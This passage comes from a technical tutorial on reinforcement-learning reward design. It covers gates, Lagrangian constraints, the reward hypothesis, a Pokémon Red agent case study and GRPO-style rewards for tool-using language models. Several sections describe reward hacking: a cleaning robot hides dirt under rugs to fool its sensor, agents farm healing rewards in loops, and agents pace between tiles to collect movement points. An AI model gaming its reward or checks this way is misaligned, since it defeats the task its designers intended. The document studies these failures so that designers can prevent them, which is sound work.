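Knox and colleagues describe a case that calls for a gate. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of its route covered. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but the researchers would rather use the service that cancels. A gate that gives reward only on arrival lowers the first car's average to 0 and leaves the second's at 0.5. They also mention defining success as arriving without a collision. A weighted sum with 1 point for arriving and 1 for not colliding would give a parked car 1 point, while a gate would give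 it 0.

Multiplying signals works like a gradual gate, because a low score on one reduces the value of the others. For the three policies above, the products are 0, 0 and 0.16, so the balanced policy scores highest. The signals must not be negative, or two negative scores will multiply to a positive one. The product also shrinks as the designer adds signals with scores below 1. Five scores of 0.5 multiply to about 0.03, which may be too small a reward to guide an untrained agent.

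Gates also make rewards sparser, and they remove any reason to limit damage after a failure. If a collision cancels the whole reward, a car that scrapes a kerb early in the trip loses nothing more by driving recklessly for the rest of it. To prevent this, the designer can end the episode at the first collision or keep a separate penalty for each further one.

### Constraints

A constraint sets a limit on one signal while the agent maximises another. In symbols, the agent should find the policy π with the highest expected return J_R(π), subject to

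J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the expected cost, such as energy used, and d is the limit. A designer often knows the limit, for example from the size of a battery, without knowing what a unit of energy should be worth in points.

The usual way to train with a constraint is to turn it back into a penalty and let the algorithm find the weight. The formula that combines them is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

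The weight λ is the multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises. If the agent stays below it, the penalty falls, but never below zero.

With a step penalty of 0.004, the delivery robot's risky route was worth 0.64 and used 90 units of energy, and its safe route was worth 0.55 and used 50. Suppose the designer allows an average of 60 units and sets η to 0.0001. To keep the example simple, assume that the robot finds the best route for each new λ before the next update:

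| Update | λ before | Better route | Energy used | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Risky | 90 | 0 + 0.0001 × 30 = 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | Safe | 50 | 0.003 − 0.0001 × 10 = 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.002 | Risky | 90 | 0.002 + 0.0001 × 30 = 0.005 |

After the third update, the robot takes the safe route three times while λ falls back to 0.002, and then the cycle repeats. It takes the risky route once in every four rounds and averages exactly 60 units.

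The routes tie when λ is 0.00225. With any other fixed penalty, one route is strictly better, so the robot would always use 90 units or always use 50. At 0.00225, all mixtures of the two are equally good, so maximising the penalised reward doesn't single out the one that averages 60 units. That mixture is the best policy within the limit, worth 0.5725 compared with 0.55 for always taking the safe route. Constrained problems can therefore require a policy that chooses at random, although ordinary reward maximisation never requires one.

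The mixture also shows that individual runs can exceed the limit even when this kind of constraint is met. A quarter of the trips use 90 units, so the limit would be useless if the battery held only 60. A designer who needs the limit to hold on every run has to enforce it directly, for instance by blocking actions that would exceed it.

### Game characters with several limits

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested constraints on video game characters in work with the games company Ubisoft. In a small arena, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99 percent of the time.

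They first tried to get this behaviour with weighted penalties. For each requirement, they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it and many also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 agents met both and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did.

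They then replaced the weights with limits. They recorded a 1 for each step where the agent broke a requirement and a 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of time spent breaking it. This lets a designer set a limit such as "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" without working out how many points to deduct for each step in lava.

Agents trained with one limit at a time learned to respect it and reach the goal. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits together, adding limits on speed and jumping, the agent respected all five but failed completely at navigation. Any movement towards the goal risked breaking a limit, so the penalties kept the agent repeating harmless behaviour.

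The solution was to also require the agent to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes. While the agent fell short, the multiplier for success rose, which made it worth breaking other limits for a time. Training was fastest when this multiplier also increased the weight on the main reward, which included small rewards for getting closer to the goal. The final agents met all five limits and reached the goal. The method also worked with four limits in a much larger world with buildings and mountains, though training there took up to 50 million steps.

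Multipliers can also grow too large. In one test, researchers trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under a limit it couldn't meet, which was never to touch the ground. The multiplier rose with every update until learning collapsed, and the agent didn't recover when the researchers replaced the limit with a feasible one. They prevented this by scaling the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight on the main reward was always 1.

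The comparison with weighted penalties is uneven because agents in the weight search trained for 3 million steps, while those with five limits trained for 10 million. A skilled designer would also search more efficiently than a fixed grid does. Even so, the amount of training the search requires is a real problem, because each extra requirement multiplied the number of training runs by seven. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies constraints to a newer family of learning algorithms.

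These limits apply to the finished policy. During training, the agent breaks them while the multipliers adjust, which is harmless in a video game but could do damage with a real robot.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A constraint can also target a known form of reward hacking. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simulated robot can carry one patch at a time to the bin or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor supplies the reward by counting the cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt earns as much as removing it. The task metric counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

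An agent trained on the sensor reward for 500 episodes covered two patches in its final test and delivered none. For a second agent, Osei added a cost of 1 for each patch covered and for any patch the robot was still carrying when time ran out. In this small world, the costs measure the gap between the two scores exactly:

sensor gain = patches delivered + cost

When a patch stops looking dirty, its dirt is in the bin, under a rug or held by the robot. The gap between the number of patches that stop looking dirty and the number whose dirt reaches the bin is therefore the number whose dirt is under a rug or held by the robot, so the training reward can penalise that gap without measuring deliveries.

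| Final test | Sensor gain | Patches delivered | Patches covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With penalty | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The second agent stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Osei writes that it also stopped abandoning dirt, but a cost of 1 with no covered patches means it was still carrying a patch at the end.

The method is a weighted penalty because the multiplier stayed fixed at 2, although the study calls it constrained reinforcement learning. Covering a patch earned 1 point and lost 2, which explains why the agent stopped doing it. The penalty for abandoning dirt was weaker because it arrived only at the last step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a loss of 2 points at least 14 steps away counts for less than 1 point now, so picking up a patch could still yield a net gain even if the agent never delivered it. The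 agent's input also did not include the time remaining.

The penalty's own effect is hard to isolate. The second agent trained for 800 episodes and learned partly from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. The results also come from a single layout and one reported test of each agent.

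The identity allows a stronger safeguard, which Osei proposed but did not test. If the environment blocks further cheating once the cost reaches a cap K, the number of patches delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K in every run. This guarantee requires listing every way to cheat in advance, which is possible in a grid with six actions but much harder elsewhere.

### Can one number express any goal?

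These alternatives raise the question of whether a single reward number can express everything a designer wants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that it can. His reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, arguing that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence. They regarded separate methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases, since one number can already represent a weighted combination of objectives.

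Vamplew and colleagues answered that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that no single number can express strict priority. They also reversed the argument about special cases. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists covers both. An agent that tracks its signals separately can adapt faster when priorities change, and people can check afterwards which trade-off it made. Vamplew and colleagues were also alarmed by Silver and colleagues' example of an agent that develops broad intelligence to collect round pebbles, which reminded them of the thought experiment about a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

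Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. Four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- **Completeness**: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
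- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence**: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity**: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, each history has a numerical value, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which it changes the value of the history so far. For the care robot, the value of a whole day is the lower of its two scores, so a single reward based on the day's history can pick out the balanced policy, which a weighted sum of averages cannot do.

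However, most algorithms need a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth condition. Adding the same first step to two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The value of a history then equals the reward for its first step plus the value of the remaining steps, discounted by that factor.

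In 2021, Abel and colleagues gave an example that breaks this condition. An agent visits two places and should go left in one and right in the other, in either order. The correct action in the second place depends on the first choice, so a reward based only on the latest step cannot express the goal. Adding the first choice to the state solves the problem. Rewarding each milestone similarly requires a record of which milestones the agent has reached.

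Strict priority and constraints violate the conditions in ways that extra memory can't fix. Under strict priority for safety, no gamble that adds any risk can match the safe option, however good the prize, which violates continuity. The delivery robot's energy limit violates independence. With an average limit of 60 units, the safe route ranks above the risky one, which uses 90. If each route is replaced by an even chance of taking it or staying at the dock, which uses no energy and earns nothing, the risky option averages 45 units and falls within the limit. It then ranks first, with a value of 0.32 against 0.275 for the safe option, even though both routes were mixed with the same alternative.

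Vamplew and colleagues are right that some coherent-looking requirements have no equivalent scalar reward, and Bowling and colleagues identify which condition each one violates. Whether a goal should meet those conditions remains open. Someone who accepts all five conditions can treat an average energy limit as a badly stated preference and ask what energy is worth, but a company with a fixed monthly budget has good reason to keep the limit.

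Using a single number as the reward has practical problems even if a suitable reward function exists for every task. Roy and colleagues observe that such a function may be too complicated for anyone to write down. The proofs also assume that the designer's preferences are already known, but in practice the designer is often still discovering them by watching what the agent does.

### Choosing a method

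| Requirement | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The designer can say how much of one signal is worth a unit of another | Weighted sum | The exchange rate may allow trades the designer would reject |
| Every run must do fairly well on all signals | Lowest score or product, calculated for each run | The reward may be too small or rare early in training |
| A signal has value only if the task succeeds | Gate | The agent has no reason to limit the damage after failing |
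| Average use must stay within a known limit | Constraint with an adjustable multiplier | Single runs can exceed the limit, and the agent may neglect the task |
| No run may exceed the limit | Hard cap that blocks actions | The designer must be able to detect every violation in advance |
| One signal outranks another at any price | Strict priority | The agent may give up everything else for a tiny gain |
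| Priorities will change after training | Set of policies for different trade-offs | Training costs more, and the designer still has to choose |

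## Worked case: an agent that plays Pokémon Red

In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a weighted sum of four reward signals, then ran ablations, removing or rescaling one signal at a time. One of the researchers was Peter Whidden, whose earlier agent stopped to watch the flowers. Language models completed whole Pokémon games in 2025, so this agent's skill is no longer remarkable, but the ablations show unusually clearly what the parts of a reward function do.

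The player leads a team of up to six Pokémon. Each has health and a level that rises with fighting. Towns have Pokémon Centers that restore health, and some have a gym leader, a strong opponent the player beats to earn a badge. If the whole team faints, the player "blacks out" and returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, or home to Pallet Town if they haven't visited one.

The task covers about the first fifth of the game, and the task metric counts seven milestones: reaching Viridian Forest, beating the first gym leader (Brock), reaching Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, beating the second gym leader (Misty), completing a quest for a character called Bill, and defeating a thief. The agent normally starts with Squirtle, a water Pokémon that does well against Brock. At each step it presses one of seven buttons. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for every event the agent completes.

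### The four terms

An event is a battle with an important trainer, a particular conversation or a step in the story. Events supply the completion signal and new map coordinates the exploration signal, while health and levels earn shaping rewards. In points and in new coordinates, the exchange rates are:

| What the agent does | Points | Worth in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an event | 2 | 400 |
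| Visits a coordinate for the first time in the episode | 0.005 | 1 |
| Restores one Pokémon from fainted to full health | 2.5 | 500 |
| Gains a level, while the team's levels total 22 or less | 0.5 | 100 |
| Gains a level above that total | 0.125 | 25 |

The healing reward is 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, summed over the team. Fully healing one fainted Pokémon therefore earns more than beating a gym leader, which counts as a single event. The agent loses no reward when its Pokémon take damage, so it can earn the healing reward again after every fight.

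The level reward depends on S, the sum of the team's levels:

R_level = 0.5 × min(S, 22 + (S − 22)/4)

The two rates in the table treat this as a running total, with the agent earning each increase. Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable level for fighting Misty and flattened the reward above it to discourage endless fights with wild Pokémon. But the formula applies the threshold to the team's combined levels, so four Pokémon reach it at an average level of 5.5, when none of them is ready for Misty. Catching a level-5 Pokémon early adds 2.5 points at once, again more than the event reward for beating a gym leader.

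### What the ablations found

Pleines and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points and compared the results with 30 playthroughs by skilled people. The ± figures are standard deviations, which measure the spread between runs.

| Version | Milestones out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 7.00 ± 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
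| No level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Baseline | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% |
| No healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two changes to the navigation reward had effects far larger than the spread between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain them. The ranking at the top of the table is much less certain. The agent without a level reward leads by 0.41 milestones, which, with five runs of each version, is only about 1.3 times the standard error (the amount such a gap typically varies by chance). Each row also reports the best result from 25 test points during training, which favours versions whose results fluctuate most.

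The highest total, 4.60 for the agent without a level reward, is also inconsistent with that agent's published success rates. A version's total should equal the sum of its success rates on the seven milestones, as it does for the baseline. For the agent without a level reward, the rates for the six milestones after Viridian Forest add up to 3.31. Even if every run reached the forest, the total would be 4.31, and the lead over the baseline would shrink to 0.12.

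Pleines and colleagues acknowledge that training was unstable and that the learning curves of different versions would be hard to tell apart if the plots showed their spreads. Five runs in one game can show that a reward function can produce a particular failure, and can reveal a very large effect, but they are too few to rank reward functions that score within half a milestone of each other. They are also no reason to expect 0.005 to be a good navigation weight in another game.

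### Walking and fighting

A signal's share of the total reward is a poor guide to how much the agent needs it. An average baseline run visited 4,275 coordinates, which earned about 21 points, as much as 10 or 11 events. Without this fairly modest reward, the agent reached no milestones. It visited only 35 coordinates and stayed near its starting point, with its Pokémon still at level 6. Events were too far apart for the agent to find by chance, and the coordinate reward had supplied the feedback between them.

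Multiplying the weight by ten caused a different failure. This agent explored, reaching 3,284 coordinates, but it hardly fought, and its best Pokémon averaged level 9. An event was now worth only 40 new coordinates. If the agent finds a new coordinate on every second step, a 100-step trainer battle takes up time in which it could have found 50. Those 50 coordinates are worth 0.25 points at the original weight and 2.5 at the higher one, while the battle's event is worth 2.

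Yet Whidden's earlier agent did better with the higher weight. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to episode length. Whidden's episodes always lasted 81,920 steps, while theirs started short and grew only when the agent completed events. To check, they trained their own agent with the tenfold weight and the longer fixed episodes. It reached Cerulean City but still avoided battles and menus, which they interpret as saving steps for exploration. The same weight can be tolerable or far too high depending on how long an episode lasts.

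The growing step budget gives the agent little reason to fight. Each event adds 2,048 steps, but they come at the end of the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.997. At the start of a 10,240-step episode, any reward from those extra steps is discounted to practically nothing.

The level reward mostly encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon, as a formula based on the team's total level would. Without it, the agent's team averaged 1.58 Pokémon instead of 3.48, but its strongest Pokémon reached almost the same level (27.45 versus 27.52). Pleines and colleagues suggest that trainer battles provide enough experience early on, so the agent can safely run from wild Pokémon. They expect a small, undertrained team to become an obstacle later in the game, but their agents never got far enough to test this.

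### The healing loop

The healing reward hindered progress most when the agent started with Bulbasaur. All five versions of this agent learned to reach Mt. Moon, where wild bats called Zubat live, but none reached Cerulean City. Bulbasaur has a move, Leech Seed, that restores its health by draining the opponent's, and Zubat has a similar move. A battle between them could therefore go on almost indefinitely, and the agent collected a reward every time Bulbasaur gained health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent healed it at a Pokémon Center and collected another reward. The agent averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with about 13 for the baseline.

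When trained without the healing reward, the same agent completed about six more events and visited about 2,500 more coordinates, which together are worth 25 points. The healing loop could make up for this lost progress by earning 0.063 points on each of its 399 heals, which is the reward for restoring only 2.5 percent of one Pokémon's health.

Similar loops appeared with other starting conditions. In at least one of five runs with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, the agent fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and kept returning to the player's mother, who heals the team for free. The same happened to an agent that chose its own starting Pokémon and to one with a memory. The agent that chose its own Pokémon beat Brock in 79 percent of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs near 99 percent and one at zero would produce those figures, and in that case no run would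 be close to the average.

Deleting the term has a drawback. The Squirtle agent then averaged 0.04 Pokémon Center visits per episode instead of 19. It still blacked out between 9 and 10 times, much like the baseline, but woke up in Pallet Town and had to walk back. Pleines and colleagues attribute the weaker results to this walking. The agent took longer to reach Cerulean City (28,813 steps against 25,299), although the spreads overlap. With Bulbasaur, however, removing the term raised the share of episodes that reached the city from 0 to 26 percent.

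Pleines and colleagues conclude that the term needs rethinking but do not test a replacement. Potential-based shaping would be one candidate, since the agent would then get no net reward from this term for losing and regaining the same health.

### The nearest Pokémon

When the agent could choose its starter, it consistently picked Charmander, a poor choice against Brock. In runs without the healing reward, where healing loops could not skew the results, agents needed an average of 11,694 steps to beat Brock with Charmander and 5,497 with Squirtle.

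Pleines and colleagues attribute the choice to distance. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press than reaching Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more. Picking any of them immediately earns an event reward and a level reward, which total 4.5 points for a level-5 Pokémon. With γ at 0.997, delaying those points by one step lowers their value by 0.0135.

The advantage against Brock comes much too late to make up for the extra button press. The effective horizon is about 333 steps, and Pleines and colleagues put the fight more than 3,000 steps away. A reward that distant keeps about 0.012 percent of its value, so the 2 points for beating Brock count for 0.00024. Even if choosing Squirtle raised the chance of winning from zero to 100 percent, it would add less than a fiftieth of the reward lost to the extra button press.

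The arithmetic supports the explanation from Pleines and colleagues, but it remains a conjecture because they didn't test whether rearranging the three Pokémon changed the choice. The learning algorithm also trained on stretches of 2,048 steps, too short to contain both the choice and the fight with Brock. A higher discount factor would in principle correct the preference. At 0.9995, the agent loses 0.00225 points to the delay, and the later victory over Brock counts for about 0.45. Pleines and colleagues tried that value while tuning the algorithm and settled on 0.997, so a setting chosen for training also determined how much weight beating Brock carried. They suggest treating the choice of a starter as a single high-level action, which would remove the difference in time.

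The agent spent some of the steps before later rewards just waiting. Watching a Pokémon evolve into a stronger form takes about 15 steps, and dialogue and battle animations take many more. In a version with the same rewards but faster text and no battle animations, the agent beat Brock in 3,753 steps instead of 5,587 and averaged 4.40 milestones, with a standard deviation of 0.8. No change to the reward function did better with reasonable certainty.

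### The skipped badge and the unfinished quest

The agent can get from Cerulean City to the next town by completing Bill's quest, without beating Misty. The agent with a memory completed the quest in 48 percent of episodes and beat Misty in 21 percent. The Charmander agent completed the quest in 17 percent and beat Misty in 2 percent. Misty's water Pokémon make her especially hard for Charmander, and beating her earns 2 points, the same as an optional event such as getting a potion from a bystander.

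Pleines and colleagues take the skipping as a sign that critical events may need stronger feedback. That is plausible but untested, and a larger reward alone wouldn't enable a weak team to win. The agent also needs the badge later. *The Pokémon Environment*, part of an account of a related project by co-author David Rubinstein, includes a chart showing that the player has to beat Misty before using a move called Cut. Only Cut can remove the tree that blocks the third gym, so an agent that skips the badge can collect rewards for a while without being able to reach that gym.

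The failures on Bill's quest had little to do with the reward weights. The quest requires three interactions in order, and leaving the house resets them. The version with fast text visited the house in 71 percent of episodes but completed the quest in only 19 percent. The agent with a memory visited in 49 percent and completed the quest in 48 percent, so it almost always finished once it reached the house. This suggests that the others were losing track of the sequence, and that changing the quest's reward would have been the wrong fix.

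### PokeRL's penalties for going in circles

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) tried to prevent loops by penalising them. They trained separate agents on three short tasks from the start of *Pokémon Red*: leaving the player's house, finding tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. Stepping onto a tile for the first time earns 1.7 points, made up of 1 for the new tile, 0.5 for the first visit and 0.2 for the distance moved. Reaching tall grass earns 20 points, the equivalent of about 12 new tiles, and winning the battle earns 50, the equivalent of about 29. This favours movement far more heavily than Pleines and colleagues' reward function, in which an event was worth 400 new tiles.

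Early agents paced between two tiles to collect movement rewards, or pressed the A button over and over. Mudireddy and Patibandla added small penalties for visiting a tile more than three times, repeating a pattern of actions, returning to the same small area, and pressing one button several times in a row. They also removed the Start and Select buttons. They set the penalties between 0.02 and 0.2 points because large penalties had made training collapse.

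These penalties are small compared with the rewards they have to offset. Moving one tile in any direction earns 0.2 points for distance alone, as much as the largest single penalty, so pacing loses points only when several penalties apply at once. Changing maps earns 10 points, and entering a map for the first time in the episode earns a separate 5. If the 10 points are available at every change, an agent can collect them repeatedly by going up and down the stairs. Limiting each reward to the first visit would address the source of such loops directly.

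The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent, in samples of 1,000. Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than 10 times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times. The penalties target these same behaviours, so the drop shows that the agents learned to avoid the penalties, not that they played better. The final agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, found the grass in about 60 percent and won about half their battles. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents trained without penalties, so it is unknown how much the penalties contributed to these results. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, and some test runs needed a person to get the agent through dialogue.

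Another of their results conflicts with their own action counts. They report that the entropy of the agent's actions, a measure of how evenly it uses its buttons, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits after the changes. Before the changes, the agent pressed A 32.1 percent of the time, did nothing 28.4 percent of the time and moved 27.2 percent of the time. Even if all movement went in one direction and a single button accounted for the remaining 12.3 percent, the entropy would be 1.92 bits. The reported 1.21 bits is therefore too low, and the evenness may not have increased. The action counts do show a shift towards movement, which rose to 68.2 percent.

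In the study's clearest comparison, adding a map of visited tiles to the agent's input raised the average number of different positions per episode in the grass task from 34.2 to 48.1. Each version was trained for 300,000 steps. Pleines and colleagues' agent had a similar map from the start.

### Playing to the end

Rubinstein's project aimed to cover the whole game. *The Pokémon Environment* describes how the team moved from episodes of fixed length to longer and longer ones, then to a single episode for the entire game. The program periodically erases its record of the places the agent has visited, so the agent can earn exploration rewards there again while the game continues.

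*Results and Concluding Thoughts* reports that the agent can finish *Pokémon Red* with help from the program, which supplies unlimited money, discards surplus items and solves some of the puzzles. The team has seen winning runs with any one of these aids removed, but no stable run with all of them removed. They found exploration rewards powerful but hard to tune. Their least favourite addition was a reward tied to particular maps, which they kept because the agent can't read the game's text.

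## Rewards for language-model agents that use tools

Unlike the *Pokémon Red* agent, which started out pressing buttons at random, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and many models have also practised calling tools. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes a tool call, such as a search query or a few lines of code, in an agreed format, a program runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then continues until it gives an answer, and the whole sequence is one rollout.

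### What the four signals become

| Signal | Usual measure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A final answer that matches a known one, or the share of required steps carried out | Guessing, or making every call that might count |
| Speed | Turns or seconds before the answer | Answering before checking |
| Efficiency | Tokens and tool calls | Giving up on tools altogether |
| Exploration | Extra searches and reworded queries | Searching only to collect the bonus |

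When a model can make several tool calls in one turn, its speed depends on how it groups the calls as well as how many it makes. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos, using a tool that takes a closer look at a chosen stretch. When the trained model requested several stretches at once instead of one after another, the average time per question fell from 80.1 to 48.5 seconds. The number of tokens processed also fell, from 136,502 to 77,380, because the model reread the accumulated material fewer times. A penalty per call doesn't reward these savings, because it is the same for three calls whether the model makes them in one turn or three.

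Tool calls can also reduce the number of tokens a model generates. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code for the difficult calculations in competition mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, it used about 27,200 tokens per problem, while a version that worked everything out in text used 32,300 and got fewer answers right. A reward that penalizes only tool calls could therefore make the model generate more tokens.

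Time is awkward to penalize because much of it depends on the systems around the model. Luo and colleagues cut the wait for a tool call from 175 seconds to 1.2 by spreading the code over many machines. With a per-second penalty, the same call would have been penalized almost 150 times as much before the change.

### How this differs from games

A pretrained model often gets part of a new task right on its first attempt, whereas an untrained game agent may never reach the goal. The pretrained model can also answer from memory instead of using its tools.

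A designer can also give a language model written instructions, though this may achieve less than training. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for web research. Instructions to avoid repeated checks and limit tool calls reduced the average number of tool-call rounds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, from 20.56 to 18.70, but accuracy also fell, from 68.2 to 66.3 percent. Further training that favoured short, correct rollouts cut the rounds to 10.61 and raised accuracy to 70.9 percent.

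The *Pokémon Red* agent could only choose among seven buttons, but a language model can write anything, including the name of a tool that doesn't exist or a call with a missing bracket that the program can't read. Many reward functions therefore include a format signal for output that the program can process. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant for financial advisers that invented tool names in about 8 percent of its calls before reinforcement learning and in under 1 percent afterwards. The program helped by returning a list of valid names whenever the assistant invented one.

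Sometimes an agent should not call any tool. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) included 1,122 training examples that needed no tool. On these examples, they gave the model 1 point for making no calls and 0 for making any.

The score can also be less reliable than in a game. Open questions have many acceptable answers, so another language model often judges them. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent with a judge that grades each answer at one of five levels, and any mistakes the judge makes become part of the reward. Changes to a tool can also make scores unreliable. Liu scored calls by running them against a copy of a company's data services, and when one service renamed a field, the accuracy scores dropped to zero for two days.

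### Group-relative advantage

Algorithms such as PPO train a second network to estimate the return from each state and compare what happened with that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares several attempts at the same question instead:

1. The model produces a group of rollouts for one question, often 8 or 16.
2. The reward function scores each rollout.
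3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It makes the tokens in rollouts with positive results more likely and those in rollouts with negative results less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

The number from step 4 is the advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the reward for rollout i. Every token the model wrote in that rollout gets the same advantage, and the algorithm ignores text that came from the tools. If a good rollout contains three useful searches and a pointless one, the update makes all four more likely. The pointless search becomes rarer only if rollouts without it tend to earn more.

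### When the size of a charge stops mattering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each tool call subtracts 0.01. Four rollouts reach the correct answer with 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls, so their rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.0224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

With a penalty of 0.1 per call, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The differences between them are ten times as large as with a penalty of 0.01, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are still 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When rollouts differ only in their penalties, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight. The designer may have meant 0.01 to have only a weak effect, but in this group it has the same effect as 0.1.

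The weight does matter when some rollouts succeed and others fail. Here, three rollouts answer correctly and one gives a wrong answer without calling any tools:

| Rollout | Advantage at 0.01 per call | Advantage at 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Correct, 4 calls | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Correct, 6 calls | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | −1.52 |

With the smaller penalty for tool calls, the algorithm reinforces all three correct rollouts almost equally. The larger penalty makes it discourage one of them because it used six calls.

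The balance therefore shifts as the model improves, even if the designer changes nothing. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, all eight rollouts in a group succeed about 0.4 percent of the time. At a success rate of 90 percent, all eight succeed in 43 percent of groups, and the efficiency penalty acts at full strength in those groups.

The same thing happens when every rollout fails, but the consequences are worse. Four wrong rollouts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls receive rewards from −0.02 to −0.08, and their advantages again range from 1.34 to −1.34. However small the penalty per call, the algorithm would teach the model to fail with fewer calls on questions that are still too hard for it. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this, because all four wrong rollouts then receive zero reward and the group has no effect on training.

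Some designers, such as Luo and colleagues, leave out problems where the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. This preserves more of the designer's chosen weights, but the model then can't learn to make fewer tool calls on problems it always solves.

### Normalising each signal separately

Adding the signals before normalising them can hide which one a rollout did well on. Suppose one rollout gives a correct answer in the wrong format, two give wrong answers in the right format, and one fails at both. If correctness and format each earn one point, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage.

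GDPO, a method from 2026, normalises each signal within the group before adding them. Only one of the four rollouts is correct, so it gets 1.73 for correctness and the rest get −0.58. For format, the two valid rollouts get 1 and the others get −1. The correct rollout has invalid format, so its sum is 0.73. The two rollouts with valid format get 0.42 each, and the last gets −1.58. The correct rollout now ranks first because correct answers are rarer than valid formatting in this group. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch of questions.

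Under this method, any weight applied before normalising has no effect, even in mixed groups, so a penalty of 0.01 per call gives the same result as a penalty of 0.1. In the group with three correct rollouts and one wrong one, weighting correctness and calls equally after normalising gives the correct rollouts scores of 1.02, 0.13 and −0.76. The wrong rollout, which made no calls, gets −0.39, which is higher than the score of the correct rollout that made six.

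A gate that gives efficiency rewards only to correct rollouts fixes this. If the correct rollouts earn efficiency scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the wrong one earns 0, the sums of the normalised scores become 1.76, 1.08, 0.41 and −3.25. The designer can also apply weights after normalising, because normalisation cancels any weights applied before it.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) objects to both GRPO and GDPO because models learn some signals sooner than others. Once nearly every rollout does well on a signal, the small differences that remain are mostly chance. GRPO adds these differences to the total, where they can cancel a small but real difference in another signal. GDPO scales them up to the size of the differences in a signal the model is still learning.

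Their remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, sets each signal's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / mean

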